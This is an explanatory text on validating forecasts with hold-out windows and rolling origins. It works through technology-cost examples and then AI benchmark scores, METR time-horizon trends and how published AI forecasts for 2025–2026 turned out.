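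The windows from years 5, 8 and 11 are not enough to estimate the probability of a slowdown, because one slowdown in 14 years is very little evidence of how often they happen. A pool of many technologies would be a better source. Taking a simple average over windows means assuming that future conditions will occur in the same proportions as in the test.

The best default is to test on every window the record allows, then show the results for recent windows separately. A forecaster who gives recent windows more weight should have a reason that was clear before they saw the scores, such as a new manufacturing process or a change in how the data are collected.

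### What to report

Air-quality forecasting studies suggest that a single model ranking often leaves out important information. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) reports a reversal at one monitoring station in Elche, Spain, when models were evaluated with rolling origins. In *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, Monahan and da Silva (2026) then checked whether this was unusual by comparing three models at 425 European and 365 US stations, using both a fixed split and rolling origins.

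Monahan and da Silva found that switching between the two designs changed the winning model at 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the US ones. With nine models instead of three, the European figure rose to 60.2%. For comparison, they made small changes within each design, such as moving the dates on which the models were refitted, while scoring the same days. These changes altered the winner at only 0.8% and 4.9% of the European stations. Monahan and da Silva recommend that researchers report how much a ranking varies under reasonable changes to the test.

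Before calculating any errors, a technology forecaster can fix the hold-out window by choosing the horizons that the decision requires and the smallest acceptable number of fitting values, then using every origin that meets both conditions. This prevents the forecaster from searching for a favorable starting date. After the test, the forecaster can report the errors by origin and horizon and state which windows reverse the overall result.

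The table does this for the recent-trend and no-change forecasts in the constructed series. It uses every origin from year 5 to year 11, with at least six fitting values for each, and gives errors in doublings.

| Origin | Recent trend: 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | No change: 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Year 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
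| Year 7 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Year 8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Year 9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Year 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Year 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The mean error over all seven origins is 0.46 for the recent trend and 1.2 for no change. A fair summary would add that the recent trend was more accurate from five origins, tied with no change from the year 9 origin, and was less accurate at every horizon from the year 8 origin, just as growth slowed. It would also note that the seven windows overlap and contain only one slowdown.

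## Testing extrapolations of AI performance

AI performance has no data comparable to the nearly 70 years of solar module prices in dollars per watt, because the best AI models soon get almost everything right on any fixed test, and researchers then move on to a harder one. Forecasters have to work with short records, scores that can't exceed 100% and only a few record-setting models.

### Percentages near the ceiling

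AI researchers usually report the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. They call such a set a *benchmark*, but the term *test suite* avoids confusion with a benchmark forecast.

Suppose a forecaster predicts a score of 97% and the actual score is 99%. The percentage error is 2% for the success rate but 200% for the failure rate, which was forecast at 3% and turned out to be 1%. MAPE similarly depends on whether the forecast is of cost per unit or units per dollar. Log errors are the same size for cost per unit and units per dollar, but they still differ between success and failure rates, at 0.02 and −1.10 in this example.

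Either finished jobs or failures can be the right thing to count, depending on how the forecast is used. A firm that counts finished jobs would barely notice the forecast error, but a firm that pays people to repair each failure would need only a third of the staff it had planned for.

The *logit* scale gives the same size of error for both counts. It takes the logarithm of the odds of success:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

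The forecast odds were 32 to 1 and the actual odds were 99 to 1. Their logits are 3.48 and 4.60, so the error is 1.12, or a factor of about three in the odds. Using the odds of failure instead would change only the sign of the error.

A logistic curve that runs from 0 to 100% becomes a straight line on the logit scale. The step from 5% to 10% is as long as the step from 50% to 68% or from 90% to 95%. A forecaster who expects steady progress can therefore extend a straight line without predicting a score below 0 or above 100%.

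The logit is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts, but the result then depends on the number of questions. A perfect score has a logit of 4.6 with 50 questions and 6.9 with 500.

Chance also affects logit errors more when scores are near 0% or 100%. On a suite of 50 questions, going from 25 to 26 correct answers adds 0.08 to the logit, while going from 48 to 49 adds 0.71. A few scores near 100% can therefore dominate an average of logit errors. Excluding every score above 95% would mean selecting cases by their outcome, so it is safer to report errors in both logits and percentage points.

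The real limits of a benchmark score may not be 0 and 100%. Guessing gets about 25% on questions with four options. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect AI model will score about 95%, so a model that scores 94% has almost no room to improve. The tester can rescale scores to the range between guessing and the true ceiling, provided the ceiling was known at the forecast origin.

Faults in a suite often become apparent only after strong models have attempted it. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from public code repositories. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI judged that the suite had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

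### A short window before a rapid rise

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later reached 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

Suppose the score rose between those two figures at a constant rate on the logit scale. It would then have been 12% two months after launch. The table shows what four techniques would have forecast from the first two months of scores.

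| Technique | Month 3 forecast | Month 3 error | Month 14 forecast | Month 14 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12.0% | 6.0 points | 12% | 86 points |
| Straight line in points | 15.5% | 2.5 points | 54% | 44 points |
| Exponential | 18.6% | −0.6 points | over 2,000% | impossible score |
| Straight line in logits | 18.0% | 0 | 97.6% | 0 |

The exponential trend would have looked excellent with a one-month hold-out window, although it passes 100% before the seventh month. Even the no-change forecast would have missed by only six points in that window. The logit line has no error because the example assumes that scores follow it. Real scores move in jumps, and part of their rise may come from the revision of the problems.

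A window that starts after the rise is no better, because once the best score is 97.6%, a no-change forecast can be at most 2.4 points too low, however much AI improves.

### Withholding by date, compute or family

Most forecasts of future AI performance should be tested by withholding the newest models. But some forecasts are about how a larger model will perform, regardless of when it is built. To test those, researchers sort models by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, fit a curve to the models trained with less compute, and use it to predict the performance of those trained with more.

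In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen tested extrapolations of AI performance against withheld data across a tenfold increase in compute. The average absolute error was 18 percentage points for individual tasks in the BIG-Bench Hard suite, but 6 points for the combined score, an average over many tasks that hides sudden improvements on single ones.

Splitting the data by compute can leak later information into the forecast. A small model from 2025 may have benefited from training methods that nobody knew in 2023. If a forecaster uses it to predict the performance of a large model from 2023, the fitting data include a result from after the outcome. The forecaster can avoid this by withholding models that are both larger and newer than those used for fitting.

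The third option is to hide a whole *model family*, a group of models that one developer trained in a similar way at several sizes. This tests whether a rule holds for a new developer's models. The tester should hide all the members together, as with closely related cost series.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compares families of language models by combining scores from several test suites into a few general measures of ability. The first measure captured about 80% of the variation between models. The paper then relates these measures to performance on other tasks. Some abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in large models followed smooth curves that could be fitted to smaller ones. However, the method can forecast a new family's performance only once at least some of its members have been scored.

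Training compute has since become a less useful input. Developers of the leading models mostly stopped publishing it, and from late 2024 they also trained models to use much more computation while answering, so two models with equal training compute can now perform very differently. The idea of a common ability scale has lasted better. For example, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmark suites into one number.

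### Six techniques on 38 models

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a hindcast to compare several of these approaches. They divided 38 language models with scores on six suites into four groups of about equal size by release date. They then forecast each group from all the earlier ones in a rolling-origin test with a growing window.

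Each technique predicted scores from either training compute or release date. The simplest ones fitted a logistic curve directly from that input to the score. The others used a straight line to predict an intermediate measure of ability from the input, then a logistic curve to convert that measure into a score. The intermediate measure was either *Elo*, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, or *PC-1*, the weighted combination of suite scores that captures the most variation between models.

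The table gives the RMSE for record-setting models, in percentage points.

| Route to the score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | **8.2** |

In a separate check of the ability measures, Pimpale and colleagues tried to prevent leakage by calculating PC-1 only from data available at each origin and leaving out the suite they were forecasting. Elo is harder to protect from leakage because a model's rating depends on the other models in the pool, including later ones.

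The two columns probably don't score the same models, because a model counts as record-setting by date if no earlier model scored higher, and by compute if no model with less compute scored higher. Comparing two routes that start from the same input is therefore fairer than comparing a route that starts from compute with one that starts from date. The hindcast also lacks a no-change forecast as a baseline, so an RMSE of 8.2 points can't be turned into a skill score.

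A bigger limitation is that some of the test windows lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they had little evidence about longer periods. They then used the route from date through Elo to forecast about a year ahead. This route had come second in the hindcast, but Elo ratings were available for almost all the leading models.

### How the forecasts for early 2026 turned out

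These advance forecasts, published in February 2025, came in two versions. The *low elicitation* version used results from running each model with a simple set of tools, and the *high elicitation* version used the best publicly reported results, often from teams that had tuned their tools to the suite.

| Suite | Low-elicitation forecast, January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
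| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, expert = 1) | 0.73 | |

The SWE-bench forecast for high elicitation was too high by 6 points, or by a factor of 1.6 in the odds. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (Anthropic, November 2025) reported a score of 80.9%, about the best at the turn of the year. A forecast of no change from a score of 62.2% already on the public leaderboard would have missed by 19 points, so the high-elicitation forecast had a skill of about 0.67 relative to that baseline.

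That is a good result for a forecast almost a year ahead, though it is only one number on one suite. Pimpale and colleagues expected their forecasts to be too low, if anything, because they did not account for models that compute more while answering. OpenAI's later findings also make the miss hard to interpret, because tests that reject correct solutions lower scores and problems that models saw in training raise them.

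The low-elicitation forecast of 54% is not comparable with Anthropic's result. A fair check would require running the newer models with the same simple tools that Pimpale and colleagues used.

The data could not narrow the forecast dates much. For example, the forecast date for AI agents to match the expert score on RE-Bench was around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An outcome inside such a wide interval would be weak evidence for the forecasting technique.

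### A measure without a ceiling

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI, measures performance in hours instead of percentages. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI model completes in 50% of attempts. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works on it.

To estimate the horizon, METR runs a model on tasks of many lengths and fits a straight line on the logit scale. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $p$ is the chance that the model succeeds, then

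$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

The chance is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. Unlike a score, the horizon has no upper limit. A forecaster can extrapolate it as an exponential trend and measure forecast errors in logs, as with the cost of a technology.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January 2026 with a revised suite. The doubling time depended heavily on the years fitted.

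| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The revised figure for 2019 onwards still uses the original estimates for models from before 2023. In the other rows, changing the tasks also changed the trend. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for the newer GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. A hindcast that used the revised horizons would start from values that weren't available at the time of the forecast.

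The measure of difficulty can have a similar effect. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the team's own tasks. The SWE-bench task times were people's estimates, which were too short for the easiest problems. This probably lowered the horizons of weaker models and exaggerated the growth.

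### How well earlier fits predicted later models

Forecasters could choose between two trends in the March 2025 paper, a long-run doubling time of seven months and a doubling time of 143 days for 2024 models. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a trend based only on models from 2024 and 2025, because it was fitted to seven leading models.

The table extends both trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with a horizon of just under an hour. The horizons for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from the original suite. For Claude Opus 4.6, both the starting value and the outcome come from the revised suite, and the outcome is METR's figure after it corrected a mistake in its analysis in March 2026.

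| | GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate | 2.3 hours | 4.8 hours | 12 hours |
| Forecast, seven-month doubling | 1.6 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Forecast, 143-day doubling | 2.1 hours | 3.5 hours | 5.4 hours |
| No change | 0.9 hours | 0.9 hours | 1.0 hours |

Both trends gave forecasts that were too low for all three models, by growing factors of 1.4, 2.1 and 3.9 for the long-run trend and 1.1, 1.4 and 2.2 for the faster one. Both were still much more accurate than a no-change forecast. The three models lie on the same path, so they amount to roughly one trial, and picking the faster trend because it was more accurate here would be choosing with hindsight.

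The measured outcomes are uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 on the original suite was 1.8 to 21 hours, which includes the long-run forecast. For Opus 4.6 it was 5.3 to 66 hours, which excludes the long-run forecast and barely includes the faster one.

It was hard to tell at the time whether progress had sped up. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. The 2024 figure is well above the 143 days that Kwa and colleagues had calculated from that year's models. So few models set records in a year that the estimate depends heavily on which ones the analyst includes. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) treats the January update as confirmation of the speed-up, but forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

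METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update put the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. Extending January's three trends from Opus 4.5 to early September gives about 15 hours for the trend from 2019, 25 for the trend from 2023 and 50 for the trend from 2024. If a work week is 40 hours, the trend from 2019 was again much too low, while the trend from 2023 was too low and the trend from 2024 too high by smaller factors. This is only a rough check, because the new suite contains longer tasks.

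The 2025 paper also forecast when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Its 80% interval, based on the long-run trend, ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Going from 40 to 167 hours takes about two doublings. AI would get there in spring 2027 if each doubling took 3.6 months, or in late 2027 if each took seven. Unless progress slows further than that, the outcome will fall outside the interval. Kwa and colleagues had warned that the interval left out future changes in the trend, which they considered a larger source of uncertainty than those it included.

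The pace of AI progress may have increased in late 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the change is real, a hindcast that ends in October 2025 includes no data from the faster period.

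### When the best results are hardest to measure

Time horizons have no upper limit, but the length of a test suite's longest tasks limits the horizons it can measure. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it then used. METR had timed people on only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

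Leaving out unreliable values can bias a hold-out test. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software industry, omits models with horizons above 16 hours when it fits METR's trend. It also describes a hindcast that fits the trend to earlier models and compares it with later ones. Applying the same cut-off to the later models would remove those with the longest horizons and hide the largest underestimates. It would be better to keep such a model and record its horizon as "more than 16 hours". A forecast of 5 hours would then count as too low, even though the size of the error is unknown.

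Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats those times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If every horizon were twice its true value, the growth rate would still be right, but a forecast of when AI will reach a horizon of 167 hours would be off by one doubling time.

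Equal ratios of task length may also not reflect equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, replacing the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means the same log error in the horizon reflects a smaller gap in ability in the first range than in the second.

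Their curves also predicted withheld results better than the straight line did. This test measures how well the curves describe success on tasks of different lengths. Because the curves are fitted without release dates, it doesn't test whether the growth in horizons will continue.

A well-measured horizon may still be a poor guide to everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the estimated METR horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's for matching models. Naam inferred the METR horizons from Epoch AI's index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But METR's tasks are also self-contained and have answers a program can check, unlike most research. A planner forecasting how much research AI will do next year should test the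 forecasts against records of that research.

### Forecasts by people

A person may start a forecast from a trend and then depart from it for reasons that no written rule captures. The forecast's score is evidence about that person's judgement on that occasion, and nobody can test the same judgement on older data without hindsight influencing it.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), published in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra writes that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case progress had sped up, and her 80th percentile at 40 hours. If the best models reached about 40 hours by November, her adjustment was in the right direction but too small. The trend was too low by a factor of at least two, and her median by a factor of about 1.7.

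After Opus 4.6 came out in February, she raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours. That looks too high given November's figure, though the suites differ and the year had not ended.

The apparent accuracy of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, depends on which of its predictions one checks. In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform*, by tdo (2025), pointed out that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month, while the best score so far was about 75%. By November 2026, Mowshowitz judged that AI was speeding up AI research several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.
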